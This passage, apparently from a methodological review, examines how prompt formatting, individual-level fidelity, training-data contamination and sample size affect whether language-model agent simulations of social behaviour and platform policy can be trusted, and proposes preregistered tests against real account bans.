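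In simulations that use language models as agents, the way a prompt is written can affect the results more than the reform a researcher wants to test. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98 per cent of the time when their character was described in a plain paragraph and 23 per cent when the same character was described in a bulleted list. For a DeepSeek model, the format changed cooperation by at most 8 percentage points. In a simulated social network, the team measured how much like-minded agents interact. Rewriting GPT-5.2's profiles from bullet points to prose changed this measure by 0.194, while changing the size of the recommended feed changed it by 0.001. The same team argues in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness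 Audits* (2026) that claims about policy need the strictest checks of this kind.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents can reproduce how much a human group cooperates without reproducing how its members behave. Such a simulation could look accurate under the current rules and still mispredict the effect of a new one, because that effect depends on how individuals respond. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) points out that many studies never check whether agents match individual behaviour and instead rely on human raters to judge whether the agents seem plausible.

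Language-model agents can also be poor at simulating the behaviour under study. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025) run the same conversations with and without moderation, which no real platform can do, and find that personalised interventions reduce toxicity most. But *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) lists toxic behaviour among the things that such agents have trouble reproducing.

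### What an informative simulation would need

Parameters should come from data, and some would be easy to check. The baseline values in the pollution model imply that AI accounts for 88 per cent of the cost of low-quality content and 27 per cent of the cost of high-quality content. A researcher could compare these figures with the financial records of a few content farms and newsrooms.

Researchers should also publish their predictions before the real result exists. Otherwise they can adjust the simulation until it fits, and the answer may already be in the language model's training data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified the global warming experiment in all 20 of Shao and colleagues' checks, although it didn't reproduce the 79 per cent figure. Researchers should test the predictions against simple alternatives, such as "nothing will change" or "everyone else will carry on as before". The human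 data also need to be precise, because adding simulated users can't make up for a small experiment. Shao and colleagues calculated that a simulation can't pass a test with a margin of 0.1 standard deviations unless the human experiment had more than about 540 people in each group.

The strongest test would use a real policy change, such as a platform banning a set of accounts. Before the ban, Verdolotti and colleagues could fit their simulator to existing data and forecast the result. One ban would not be enough, because outside events also affect what people share, as the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine did in Italy. The two estimates, 7.5 and 5.9 points, are only 1.6 points apart. If outside events typically shifted the result by 5 points, researchers would need about 40 separate bans to tell the estimates apart.

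Researchers could learn more from each ban by counting original posts and reshares separately. The simulator's agents follow fixed rules, so it predicts that the remaining users will reshare different things but write the same posts as before. If a ban deters people, they should also write fewer false posts of their own.
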